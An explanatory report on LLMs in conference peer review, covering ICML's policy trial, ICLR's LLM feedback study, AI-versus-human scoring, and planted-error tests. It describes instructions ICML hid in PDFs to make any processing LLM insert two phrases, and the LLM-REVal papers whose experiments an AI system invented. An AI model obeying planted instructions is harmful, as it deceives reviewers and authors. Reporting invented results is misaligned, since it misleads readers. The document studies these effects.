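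In July 2026, after the review process had ended, Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers anonymously and received 1,311 responses. Of those who said they had been under the ban, 22.5% admitted using an LLM. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% reported using one, and 36.5% reported at least one use that the policy explicitly disallowed. About a quarter (24.2%) had brainstormed feedback or questions with an LLM, 16.2% had used one to draft an outline or parts of the review, and 14.8% had used one to identify strengths or weaknesses.

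The rules did not clearly cover other common uses. Under the permissive policy, 40.7% of reviewers had asked an LLM to check technical correctness and 22.8% had used one to expand their notes into full text. Respondents who thought they might have overstepped often blamed the workload or said they were unsure what was allowed. One admitted to sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

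The survey probably understates how often people broke the ban. It left out the reviewers whom ICML had caught and sanctioned, and careful reviewers were more likely to respond. ICML gave its top award to 25% of all reviewers but to 41% of those who responded. Reweighting for this barely changes the figures (23.3% and 35.9%), but it can't correct for people who didn't want to admit breaking the ban.

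Pangram's detector suggests far more AI use. Kim and colleagues ran it on 500 reviews from each group of randomised reviewers. It labelled 51.8% of the reviews written under the ban as AI-generated or mixed, compared with 64.6% under the permissive policy, and classed the rest as human-written.

Pangram rarely mistakes human text for AI text, though Saha and colleagues caution that its training data may include some of the human reviews they tested it on. Some of the "mixed" reviews at ICML may come from grammar checkers, which the conference tolerated under the ban. Even so, a large share of reviewers under the ban probably used an LLM.

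ICML had a third test, aimed at the most blatant cases. It hid instructions in the PDFs for any LLM processing them to include two specific phrases in its answer. Both phrases appeared in about 1.5% of reviews written under the ban and 2.9% of those under the permissive policy. The test catches only reviewers who gave the PDF to an LLM that followed the instructions, and who then left both phrases in the review.

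The policies therefore changed what reviewers did, but by much less than their wording suggests. Among the randomised reviewers, the share of reviews with detectable AI involvement differed by 12.8 percentage points between the policies (95% interval about 7 to 19).

### Whether the null result refutes the ICLR finding

At ICLR, Sharma and colleagues found that AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores than human ones. At ICML, a policy that increased AI use had no visible effect on scores, but the trial was far too small to show that the ICLR gap was due to hurried or easygoing reviewers and not to LLMs.

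Suppose the LLM caused the whole gap at ICLR. AI-assisted reviews gave human-written papers 0.25 extra points, and the standard deviation of human reviewers' scores for those papers was 1.74. The effect is then

0.25 / 1.74 = 0.14 standard deviations

for each review that an LLM helped to write. At ICML, most reviewers in the two groups behaved alike, and only the extra 12.8% of reviews with AI involvement could push the average scores apart. The expected difference between the groups is

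0.14 × 0.128 = 0.018 standard deviations.

The standard deviation of a single ICML score is about one point, judging by the spread of the papers' averages and the width of the within-paper interval. The difference should therefore have been about 0.02 points, but the trial's margin of error was 0.07. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would have required about 30 times as many papers with a review from each group, which is more papers than ICML received.

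The same reasoning can be reversed to estimate an LLM's effect on a single review from the trial's result. Dividing the within-paper interval by 0.128 gives a range from about half a point lower to half a point higher on ICML's six-point scale. This range includes zero, the ICLR effect, and the possibility that LLMs make reviewers considerably harsher.

The calculation assumes that an effect measured at ICLR in 2024 and 2025 carries over to another conference, a different scale and newer models. It also assumes that two detectors measure the same thing. Sharma and colleagues used word frequencies, whereas Pangram uses a trained classifier, and the 12.8 points combine its "AI-generated" and "mixed" labels. Nobody has run the word-frequency method on the ICML reviews, so the difference by that measure could be larger or smaller.

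The gap in AI use between the two groups would have to be much larger to change the conclusion. The expected difference would reach the top of the trial's interval only if the groups differed by about 50 percentage points in the kind of AI use that mattered at ICLR.

The survey does give a difference of that size, 69 points, but it counts any use of an LLM. A reviewer who asks an LLM to explain a theorem and then writes the review alone would count as a user in the survey, but the review would count as human-written in the ICLR data. The table shows how the expected difference depends on these choices, taking one standard deviation as one point. It also includes a more extreme case, in which the extra reviews have the scores GPT-4o gave when it reviewed ICLR papers by itself. Those scores averaged 1.62 points, or 0.93 standard deviations, above the human scores.

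| Assumed effect on each extra review | Extra share of reviews under the permissive policy | Source of that share | Expected difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in AI-assisted ICLR reviews (0.14) | 12.8 points | Pangram, randomised reviewers | 0.02 |
| As in AI-assisted ICLR reviews (0.14) | 40 points | Survey for the permissive policy, Pangram for the ban | 0.06 |
| As in AI-assisted ICLR reviews (0.14) | 69 points | Survey for both | 0.10 |
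| GPT-4o's own scores (0.93) | 12.8 points | Pangram, randomised reviewers | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o's own scores (0.93) | 1.4 points | Hidden phrases | 0.01 |

The trial's interval ends at 0.07, so the result counts against two of these cases. If 69% more reviewers used an LLM under the permissive policy, and any use made them as lenient as the AI-assisted reviewers at ICLR, the scores should have differed by more than they did. But the survey's figure for LLM use under the ban is probably much too low, and with Pangram's figure instead, the expected difference falls inside the interval.

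The result also makes it unlikely that the extra AI-involved reviews had scores as inflated as GPT-4o's. That is reassuring about the effect of permitting limited AI help, but less so about reviewers who delegate the whole review. Such reviewers may be too few to affect the average score, as the hidden phrases suggest, or equally common under both policies.

The papers that ICML switched to the ban allow a slightly more sensitive test. Pangram classed 58.8% of their reviews as human-written, compared with 37.0% for the papers left under the permissive policy. This 21.8-point gap is wider than the one between randomised reviewers, probably because the switch also changed who reviewed the papers. Among reviewers who asked for the ban and got it, Pangram classed 59.0% of reviews as human-written, compared with 29.0% among those who asked for the permissive policy and got it.

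With that gap, the ICLR effect would raise the average score under the permissive policy by about 0.03 points. The measured difference was 0.01, and the published test statistic implies an interval from about -0.02 to 0.05. That interval includes both 0 and 0.03, so even this test doesn't distinguish the ICLR effect from no effect.

The acceptance rates are harder to reconcile with the earlier research. Russo Latona and colleagues found that ICLR 2024 accepted papers with one AI-assisted review 3.1 percentage points more often than similar papers without one. ICML papers had about 3.8 reviews each, so a 21.8-point gap in the share of reviews involving AI means about 0.8 more such reviews per paper under the permissive policy. If each had the effect estimated at ICLR, the acceptance rate would have been about 2.6 points higher under that policy. It was 0.5 points lower, and the upper limit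 of the 95% interval was about 1.7 points higher.

This is some evidence against an acceptance effect as large as the ICLR estimate, which was already uncertain. It isn't decisive, because the two teams probably counted different kinds of review. Russo Latona and colleagues flagged about one ICLR review in six. Pangram found AI involvement in more than half of ICML's reviews, but many of those reviewers may have used an LLM only lightly.

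### What a trial of policies can't show

Even a much larger ICML trial would not have measured the effect of letting an LLM judge a paper. The trial could detect effects only through reviewers whose LLM use depended on the policy. Reviewers who paste in an LLM's verdict whatever the rules say are equally likely to be in either group, so their effect largely cancels out. The reviewers who did respond to the policy follow rules at least some of the time, and under the permissive policy they were told to judge papers themselves.

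If leniency comes mainly from reviewers who let an LLM decide, the trial would miss almost all of it, but the ICLR records include those reviewers along with everyone else whose text looked AI-assisted. This is another reason to expect a smaller effect in the trial than the 0.02 points calculated above.

Helping with a review is also harder to separate from judging the paper than the policy implied. Saha and colleagues found that an LLM asked to polish a review may add new content, especially if the reviewer also uploads the paper or forgets to say that the content must stay the same. ICML's permissive policy allowed reviewers to upload the paper, so a reviewer could follow the policy and still submit criticism or praise that came from the LLM.

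The trial does support the narrower conclusion that allowing LLMs for comprehension and polishing did not noticeably raise scores or acceptance rates at a conference where many reviewers would use them anyway. Organisers choosing between the two policies therefore have little reason to expect the choice to affect how lenient reviewers are.

### AI feedback on reviews at ICLR 2025

The ICLR trial tested a different use of LLMs, in which the reviewer writes a review and an LLM then comments on it. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and its results. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026.

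The system checked reviews for vague or unjustified criticism, questions that the paper already answers, and unprofessional remarks. It ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model from Anthropic. Two copies of the model independently suggested feedback, a third merged their lists, a fourth removed errors and nitpicking, and a fifth put the result into a standard format. The system posted only feedback that passed automated checks, such as whether it did more than praise the reviewer.

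Reviewers received the feedback about an hour after submitting and could ignore it. Authors, area chairs and other reviewers never saw it. The LLM was not given the reviewer's scores and was instructed to skip any comment that mentioned a rating. It was also not meant to suggest new criticisms, so it could not warn reviewers about flaws they had missed.

The team randomly divided the papers into three equal groups and selected none of the reviews for feedback in one group, half in another and all in the third. There were 22,467 selected reviews and 22,364 controls. Of the selected reviews, 18,946 received feedback. Most of the others did not because the system rated them good enough already.

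Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the controls. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of the feedback, because the feedback group excludes reviewers whose reviews needed no improvement. According to an LLM that compared the old and new versions, 89% of those who revised their reviews adopted at least one suggestion. In total, they adopted about 12,000 of nearly 70,000 suggestions.

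Two AI researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases. The team had picked these cases from reviews where the reviewer adopted most of the suggestions, so the result reflects what good revisions can achieve more than the typical revision. Across all reviews selected for feedback, including those whose reviewers ignored it, reviews grew by an average of only 14 words more than those in the control group.

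### Scores and acceptance after the feedback

Reviewers who received feedback were slightly more likely to edit at least one score before the rebuttal (8.1% versus 7.5%). The average change in scores did not differ significantly between the selected reviews and the controls, either before or during the rebuttal. These results don't suggest that the feedback made reviewers more lenient or more severe.

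The recipients who revised their reviews were more likely than those who didn't to lower the soundness score and to raise their stated confidence before the rebuttal. During the rebuttal, they also raised their other scores more. But this comparison has the same weakness as the conference records, because reviewers chose whether to revise. Those who submitted early revised more often, which suggests that they were better organised or more engaged to begin with.

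ICLR accepted 32.3% of the papers that had at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of those that had none. Thakkar and colleagues report that the difference is not significant and conclude that the feedback did not substantially change acceptance rates. That conclusion is a little too strong. With about 7,700 papers in the first group and 3,850 in the second, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points, so the trial can't rule out an increase of two or three points, which would be important to authors.

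If the increase is real, leniency is only one possible cause. Authors wrote rebuttals that were 6% longer when the review had been selected for feedback, and reviewers' replies were 5.5% longer. An author who learns exactly which experiment is missing can run it, and the reviewer may then raise the score because the paper has improved or because they understand it better.

The feedback may also have softened some reviews, because the LLM was instructed to examine only the weaknesses and questions in a review and to ignore the strengths. It could ask a reviewer to justify calling the novelty limited, but not to justify calling the paper highly novel, which makes criticism more work than praise. The scores suggest that this did little harm on average, but a system that questioned praise as well would be fairer.

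In one revision that Thakkar and colleagues present as an improvement, a criticism became both better informed and milder. The reviewer first wrote that three theorems relied on a strong assumption. The LLM asked why this was a problem and suggested giving examples. The new version cites earlier work that manages without the assumption, which makes it much more useful to the authors. But it also says the assumption "seems to be an avenue for future work", which sounds less like a reason to reject the paper. One example can't show how often this happened, and the blind comparison assessed which version was better, not which was harsher.

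### A trial that comes closer

Other conference experiments leave the same gap. For example, AAAI's 2026 pilot gave every paper an AI review, so it had no comparison group without one. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, looked through about 20 papers on AI reviewing and found none that tested how AI-generated reviews affect an ordinary review process, in which authors must answer every comment.

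The experiment NeurIPS designed for 2026 would come closer, because it gives reviewers an LLM to consult while they form their opinion. It assigns conditions separately for each paper, so the same person may review one paper alone and another with the LLM. Differences between reviewers in temperament and workload would then mostly cancel out.

The NeurIPS trial could still run into the problem that weakened the ICML trial. Reviewers offered the LLM don't have to use it, and those told to work alone could use a chatbot anyway, as many apparently did under ICML's ban. But NeurIPS will log all of reviewers' exchanges with its own LLM, so researchers could see who asked for a verdict and whether the final score followed it, instead of guessing from the style of the review.

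## AI and human scores for the same papers

Researchers can also have a model score papers that people have already scored, as Sharma and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Newer models tested this way range from extremely lenient to extremely strict.

### Inflation with and without discrimination

Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 and two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, review 50 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 submissions. The prompts included reviewing guidelines, and the models filled in the review form one field at a time without web access. The team gave the models the versions that the human reviewers had read, because authors may have fixed some faults later.

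Human reviewers gave these papers an average of 4.3 out of 10. GPT-5 averaged 6.8, and the other two models averaged 7.9. All three models inflated their scores, but they differed greatly in how well their scores separated the 21 papers that ICLR accepted from the 29 it rejected.

| Reviewer | Mean for accepted papers | Mean for rejected papers | Gap in points | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
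| Humans (average per paper) | 5.18 | 3.65 | 1.53 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 6.41 | 0.87 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.95 | 7.86 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.00 | 8.03 | -0.03 | -0.1 |

The last column divides each gap by the spread of scores within the two groups, which makes it roughly comparable to d'. GPT-5's 0.9 is close to the 1.0 for one NeurIPS committee measured against another, but with only 50 papers, GPT-5's true figure could be anywhere from about 0.35 to 1.5. The human figure is inflated because it averages nearly four reviews per paper and the area chairs saw those scores before deciding.

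GPT-5 was lenient, but its scores were still informative because they correlated at 0.62 with the human averages. The other two models' scores did not correlate significantly with the human scores. Llama gave almost every paper an 8, so a stricter threshold would reject good and bad papers alike.

GPT-5 scored papers generously even though its reviews contained a median of 36 separate concerns, compared with 11 in human reviews. It apparently gave those concerns little weight in its scores.

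### Models that score much as people do

A larger comparison, *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026), found much less leniency in two of three models. It used 300 ICLR 2026 submissions on similar topics, of which ICLR had rejected 100, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 100 as orals, the small group presented as talks. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed every paper with identical instructions. The models' training data ended before the submission period, so they could not have memorised the decisions.

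| Reviewer | Median for rejected papers | Median for posters | Median for orals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (average per paper) | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Gemini gave significantly higher scores than people did in all three groups (rejected papers, posters, and orals). GPT-5.4 and Claude did not differ significantly from people on rejected papers or posters, but they scored orals lower than people did. None of the models reliably distinguished orals from posters.

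The low scores for orals are partly what one would expect from any new reviewer. ICLR chooses orals partly for their high human scores, and some of those scores are high by luck, so a second group of people would probably also have scored these papers lower. Some rejected papers had unluckily harsh reviewers, so a new reviewer with the same standards should score rejected papers slightly higher than the original reviewers did. GPT-5.4 and Claude gave them about the same scores as the original reviewers, so the models may have been a little stricter than people.

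The models' scores still separated accepted from rejected papers less well than the average human scores did. The published test statistics appear to come from half the stated sample, 100 accepted papers and 50 rejected ones. If so, the AUC was 0.79 for GPT-5.4, 0.75 for Claude, 0.69 for Gemini and 0.92 for the average human scores. Acceptance is harder to predict at real conferences, because orals made up half of the accepted papers in this sample but only about 4% of those at ICLR.

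The results for OpenAI's models depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-5.4 scored close to human reviewers here, but when Baumann and colleagues had AI reviewers score 60 papers from the same conference, GPT averaged 7.3 and Claude 6.1, while the human average was 4.3. The two studies used different prompts and mostly different model versions. The claim that LLMs are lenient is therefore too broad, and even a claim about GPT should specify the version and prompt.

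### From lenient to strict in seven months

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, tested the effect of the model version directly. In November 2026, Guo had twenty models review ICLR 2027 submissions after the first human reviews appeared but before ICLR made its decisions. ICLR now uses a scale from 1 to 4, on which 3 and 4 favour acceptance. The prompt told the models that most submissions are not accepted and instructed them not to inflate or deflate their scores.

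The older Claude and Gemini models were much more lenient than human reviewers, and the newer ones were stricter. About 24% of all first-round human ratings at ICLR 2027 favoured acceptance. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, favoured accepting 62% of 183 randomly drawn submissions, while Opus 5.5, released in September, favoured accepting 10%. Opus 5.5 favoured rejecting 95 papers that Opus 4.6 had favoured accepting, and no papers changed in the other direction. Google's models changed by about as much, from 68% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 60 papers.

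The strictest models rejected excellent work. Guo also gave them papers that had won awards at major conferences, leaving out any that a model recognised. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 16 of 20 a score of 1 or 2, and GPT-6 Astra did so for 18 of 20. On the main sample of 24 ICLR submissions, both models gave 23 papers a 2. Across all twenty models, 473 of 475 reviews of those submissions had a score of 2 or 3, compared with 60 of 72 human reviews. Scoring in such a narrow range can make a model either lenient or strict, depending on whether most of its scores are above or below the acceptance line.

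Opus 4.6 gave scores similar to people's in the study by Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, but it favoured accepting 82% of Guo's main sample of 2027 papers. The choice of papers explains at least part of this difference. When Guo gave it ICLR 2026 papers, it favoured accepting only 28% of those it did not claim to recognise. All five models that reviewed both sets rated the 2027 papers higher, by 9 to 20 percentiles. Opus 4.6 had a low threshold for acceptance, so this shift raised many papers above it.

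### Whether the criticism or the verdict changed

A model could become stricter by finding more faults or by judging the same faults more harshly. To separate the two, Guo removed all scores and recommendations from the critiques by Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, then asked each version to rate both sets without seeing the papers. Replacing the older version's critiques with the newer version's lowered the acceptance share by 35 percentage points on 79 papers. When another model rewrote the critiques in neutral language, 24 points of the difference remained, so harsher wording was not the main cause. The newer critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 in the older ones.

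The rest of the change came from the verdicts. Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 65% of the 79 papers in its own reviews, but only 28% when it rated its own critiques with the scores removed. For Opus 5.5, the figures were 14% and 7%. Opus 4.6's verdicts were much more favourable than its criticisms alone would justify. GPT-5 similarly gave high scores alongside long lists of concerns.

This comparison somewhat overstates the leniency, because a critique can omit merits that are obvious from the paper. On 22 of these papers, Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 36% when it saw only its critique, 64% when it also saw the paper, and 82% in its original reviews. Seeing the paper closed only part of the gap, so some of the leniency remains unexplained.

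The two versions ranked papers similarly despite their different verdicts. Guo asked each to estimate a paper's percentile among all submissions, and their estimates correlated at 0.73 across 57 papers. The threshold for a favorable verdict changed a great deal, but the ability to tell stronger papers from weaker ones may have changed much less. Guo has preregistered a direct test against ICLR's decisions, which are due on 16 December 2026.

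### Papers that an AI wrote

A model could also be lenient towards particular kinds of papers. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference to test whether AI reviewers favour AI authors. They collected 100 human-written ICLR submissions and had an AI system write 100 papers on the same topics. DeepSeek-R1 then played three reviewers and an area chair, and the simulation accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6.

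It accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones. The average scores were much closer, at 6.21 and 5.94. Most scores were near the acceptance threshold, so a difference of less than 0.3 points could change the outcome for many papers.

The experiments reported in the AI-written papers never took place. Running them would have taken too long, so the AI system predicted the results and wrote them up. By a sound scientific standard, none of these papers deserved acceptance. A reviewer who sees only the PDF may be unable to tell that the experiments were never run, so the 78% is stronger evidence of the limits of reviewing from text than of leniency in judging visible faults.

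Li and colleagues also asked people to compare the 15 pairs of papers on which the AI reviewer's scores differed most. In these pairs, the AI reviewer gave the AI-written papers an average of 6.5 and the human-written ones 5.68. People preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of judgments and the AI-written one in 33.3%. Fifteen pairs are too few to show that people prefer human-written papers, but their judgments clearly did not match the AI reviewer's much higher scores for the AI-written ones. Because the team picked the most extreme pairs, the disagreement between people and the AI reviewer is probably smaller across all the papers.

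DeepSeek models also wrote the AI papers, so DeepSeek-R1 may have favoured its own family's style. GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 showed the same pattern as reviewers, which suggests a broader preference for AI-written papers. Sharma and colleagues found little such favouritism in real conference records, but the papers they classed as AI-assisted may have contained mostly human work. The preference could be strong for papers an AI wrote entirely but hard to detect in papers it only helped to write.

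In the simulation, an AI also revised the rejected papers using the reviews and resubmitted them. By the third round every AI-written paper had been accepted, and after six rounds so had all but 5% of the human papers. In the AI-written papers, people found improvements on 81 of the 174 problems that rewriting could have addressed. More than half of those problems had not improved, yet the average score rose from 5.79 to 6.09, just enough for acceptance.

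### The same science in different prose

AI-written and human-written papers can differ in content as well as style. Baumann and colleagues isolated style by having LLMs rewrite 60 ICLR 2026 papers without any new experiments. AI reviewers scored the papers before and after the rewrite. Across 24 combinations of instructions and models, the rewritten papers gained an average of 0.45 points on a 1-to-10 scale. GPT reviewers generally raised their scores more than Claude reviewers did.

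Baumann and colleagues found that the rewrites mostly changed style, which might justify higher scores if the papers became clearer. But some rewrites added interpretations that the results did not support, and a careful reviewer should have marked those papers down. Li and colleagues found a similar effect when a model was told to rephrase human-written papers without changing their content. The average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 when 40% of the text was polished. Authors can therefore tune a paper to get a higher score from an AI reviewer without improving the research.

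Li and colleagues suspected a second bias, against papers that discuss risks, unfairness and other negative subjects. Human-written papers whose abstracts contained more negative words got lower scores. This is only a correlation, and papers on such subjects may differ in other ways. Guo ran a related experiment on newer models by deleting the limitations that authors had stated in 21 papers. As a control, Guo deleted the same amount of background text. Removing the limitations did not raise the scores that the three tested models gave, so stating limitations seems to lower a paper's score little or not at all.

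An author's reputation could also influence a model, and removing names from the paper may not prevent this. Opus 5.5 named a first author for 27 of 60 decided ICLR 2026 papers from their titles, and all 27 names were correct. Opus 4.6 claimed to recognise 11 decided papers while reviewing them and favoured accepting all 11, when about five would be expected from its record on similar papers. ICLR had rejected three of the 11, and a fourth had been withdrawn.

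The model does not reliably identify papers it has seen, so this apparent bonus for famous papers may not be real. It also marked 19 ICLR 2027 submissions as recognised, though all of them first appeared online at least three months after its release. It may have marked them as recognised because it rated them highly. Opus 5.5, which did remember titles, showed no such bonus. It favoured accepting five of the 14 papers it marked as recognised, the number expected from its record.

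### Repeating the same review

Some of the variation in AI scores is random. Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland measured it in *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (2026). According to Voss's *56.5% Score Drift* (2026), they generated nearly 14,000 reviews of 200 ICLR papers, with each model reviewing each paper ten times under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%.

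Ten identical scores in a row is a demanding standard. A model that gave each paper its usual score 94% of the time would meet it for only about 55% of papers. The differences were also small, with scores staying within one point for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model. A one-point difference can still change the verdict on a borderline paper.

Other models score less consistently. *Style over Substance?* (Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) had six models review ten papers ten times each. For four of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the standard deviation of the scores for a single paper was about 0.5 points. It was 0.85 for GLM 4.7 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so two Gemini reviews of the same paper would typically differ by well over a point. Rewriting a paper raised its score by an average of 0.45 points, which is about as large as the random variation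 of the more consistent models, so an author who tried it once could not tell whether a higher score came from the rewriting or from chance.

Repeatable scores don't show that a model can tell stronger papers from weaker ones. A model that gave every paper a 2 would pass the Auckland test perfectly, and in Guo's results GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come close to doing that. Scores in a narrow range tend to look reliable because they have little room to vary.

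### Agreement between AI reviewers

A conference can reduce random variation by averaging several AI reviews, but averaging can't remove errors that the models share. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other, while human reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.18 with each other. AI scores correlated at 0.15 with human scores, so AI reviewers agreed with humans almost as much as humans agreed with each other.

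AI reviewers also wrote more similar text than human reviewers did. Baumann and colleagues converted each review into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, then measured similarity on a scale where identical texts score 1. Human reviews of the same paper averaged 0.81 and AI reviews 0.88. For reviews of different papers, the averages were 0.47 for people, 0.55 for Claude and 0.65 for GPT-5.1. Some of the similarity came from stock questions. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of more than a fifth of the papers, while the most common human phrases appeared in reviews of fewer than 1% of papers.

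AI reviewers might agree because they notice the same real qualities or because they share the same biases. A study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, described in Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026), suggests both. They tested eight models from different families on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. The models' combined ratings agreed with independent human ratings about as well as those of 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would, which is respectable but well short of what eight models might suggest.

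When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. A conference that treated this agreement as evidence that the ratings were accurate would be overconfident.

The study also had nine models make final decisions from either AI or human reviews. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human ones. This comparison favours the human reviews, because the conferences had based their decisions on them.

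### Correcting the scores afterwards

The simplest correction is to subtract the average inflation from every score. For the papers Fichtl and colleagues studied, subtracting 2.5 points from GPT-5's scores would bring the average down to the human level, with 4.8 for accepted papers and 3.9 for rejected ones. The gap between the two groups would still be 0.87 points, because subtracting a constant removes inflation but doesn't change compression.

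A second method also stretches the scores. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, replace each AI score A with

A' = aA + b, where a = σ(H)/σ(A) and b = μ(H) - aμ(A).

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the human scores (H) and the AI scores (A). The new scores have the same average and spread as the human ones. For GPT-5 in Fichtl and colleagues' sample, a is about 1.2, and the gap between accepted and rejected papers grows to about 1.1 points. For Llama, a is about 5, but the gap only changes from -0.03 to -0.15. The variation in Llama's scores is mostly noise, so stretching them magnifies that noise and makes the scores look more decisive.

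Neither correction changes the order of the papers, because a is always positive, so neither improves the AUC.

Qin and colleagues tested stricter instructions on 7,083 ICLR 2024 submissions with DeepSeek-V3.2. Adding guidance for area chairs, which stressed selectivity and told the model to choose the lower score when undecided, cut the average inflation from 1.46 points to 0.20 and the average error for a single paper from 1.58 points to 0.94. The correlation between the AI and human rankings rose only from 0.377 to 0.387, although stricter instructions could in principle have changed how the model scored each paper relative to the others.

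A harsher prompt described past scoring patterns and told the model to lower its first score, usually by about a point. This reduced the average inflation to 0.05 points but weakened the rank correlation to 0.32. A conference that checked only the averages would choose this prompt, although the resulting scores rank papers less well. Correcting the overall average also left differences between research areas, so papers in some fields would still get more generous scores than others.

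Instructions can also compress scores into a narrow range instead of inflating them. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) examines AgentReview, a system that gave almost no high scores, probably because it was instructed not to give a 7 or above before the rebuttal unless a paper was exceptional. LLM-REVal's simulated reviewers were built on AgentReview, so a similar instruction may have helped to cluster their scores around 6.

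Telling a model the acceptance rate is no more dependable. When Guo told the models that ICLR accepts about 30% of papers and asked them to score accordingly, Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 92% of the main sample and Opus 5.5 favoured accepting 12%. A model that sees one paper at a time has to estimate where the top 30% begins.

Asking models for a percentile instead of a rating better separated accepted from rejected ICLR 2026 papers. The ratings of GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.49 and 0.51, but their percentiles reached 0.66 and 0.72. Gemini 4 Argon improved from 0.84 to 0.92. Compressed ratings on the four-point scale can therefore hide a model's ability to distinguish better papers from worse ones.

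Percentiles also allow a separate threshold for each model version. When Guo took the top 30% of papers by each version's own percentiles, Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 using their ratings. However, the new thresholds did not clearly bring either version closer to the human reviewers.

Any such threshold needs checking against recent human decisions whenever the model changes. Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026, so a threshold set for one year's submissions could be badly wrong for the next year's.

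## Planted errors and the wording of criticism

A score shows how favourably a reviewer judged a paper, but not whether the reviewer noticed a serious fault, such as an error in the central proof. To test this, researchers need papers with known faults, and the easiest way to get them is to insert errors into good papers.

### Spoiling a paper on purpose

To plant an error, a researcher takes a sound paper and makes one passage wrong, for example by reversing a conclusion or breaking an equation. Reviewers then read the altered version without knowing what changed. The detection rate is the share of reviews that report the error. This method doesn't require agreement on how good the paper is, so it avoids the noise in conference decisions.

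A high detection rate can be misleading, because a reviewer who objected to every paragraph would catch every planted error and be useless. The better studies also submit an unaltered copy and count false alarms, because both numbers are needed to judge how well a reviewer tells errors from sound work.

Human reviewers miss most planted errors. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes an experiment in which investigators put nine significant errors into clinical trial reports. Reviewers found three on average, and nearly a quarter found one or none. In an earlier conference experiment, only one of 79 human reviews caught an inserted flaw, though this figure depends heavily on how well hidden the flaw was. Neither result shows that people are lenient, since reviewers can't penalize an error they haven't noticed.

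### Clinical trials

In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave 15 LLMs a test of this kind. The test extended a 2008 experiment in which 607 reviewers assessed three clinical trial reports, unaware that they contained deliberate errors such as a flawed procedure for randomising patients. According to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, the human reviewers found 27% of the errors, the weakest LLM 53%, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, 96%.

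The 2008 material might have been in the models' training data. According to *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), a Russian news report, the team therefore added a second set of manuscripts, based on trials published in 2026 and containing the same 14 types of error. Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors in these newer manuscripts. Two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, graded every review against a fixed answer key, with the reviewer's identity hidden.

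Judges from Anthropic might have favoured an Anthropic reviewer by a few points, but that can't explain the gap between 27% and more than half. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol also reached 94%. The human figure may somewhat understate what people notice, because a person may see a small error and not bother to write it down. The detection rates don't show how many sound passages the models criticised.

Гоменюк, a medical journalist, would use the models like a spellchecker rather than as a replacement for reviewers, partly because an error in a report doesn't prove that the trial itself was unsound. That role seems too modest for a tool that finds three times as many methodological errors as people do. The same model, Opus 5.5, favoured accepting only 10% of ICLR submissions in Guo's tests, so at least one current model is both good at finding faults and strict about acceptance.

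### Contradictions, equations and citations

*Beyond Imitation*, by a team at Sakana AI, grades planted errors by how much of the paper depends on them. An LLM first mapped each of 257 AI conference papers, linking its main claims to its secondary claims, evidence and experimental details. The team then chose one statement from the main claims, a second that was one link away, a third that was two links away, and so on. An LLM rewrote each statement to contradict the rest of the paper. The team put each contradiction in a separate copy of the paper, which produced 1,164 test papers.

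The team's own reviewing system has Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, read a paper three times and write the review only on the last pass. Given four attempts per paper, the system caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the best of three older systems that ran on OpenAI models. It caught a smaller share of the contradictions that were further from the main claims. One of the older systems improved considerably when the team switched it to Claude, so the choice of model explains part of the gap.

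The benchmark compared only AI systems, so it gives no human detection rate. The older systems missed most contradictions of a paper's central claim but still produced fluent reviews.

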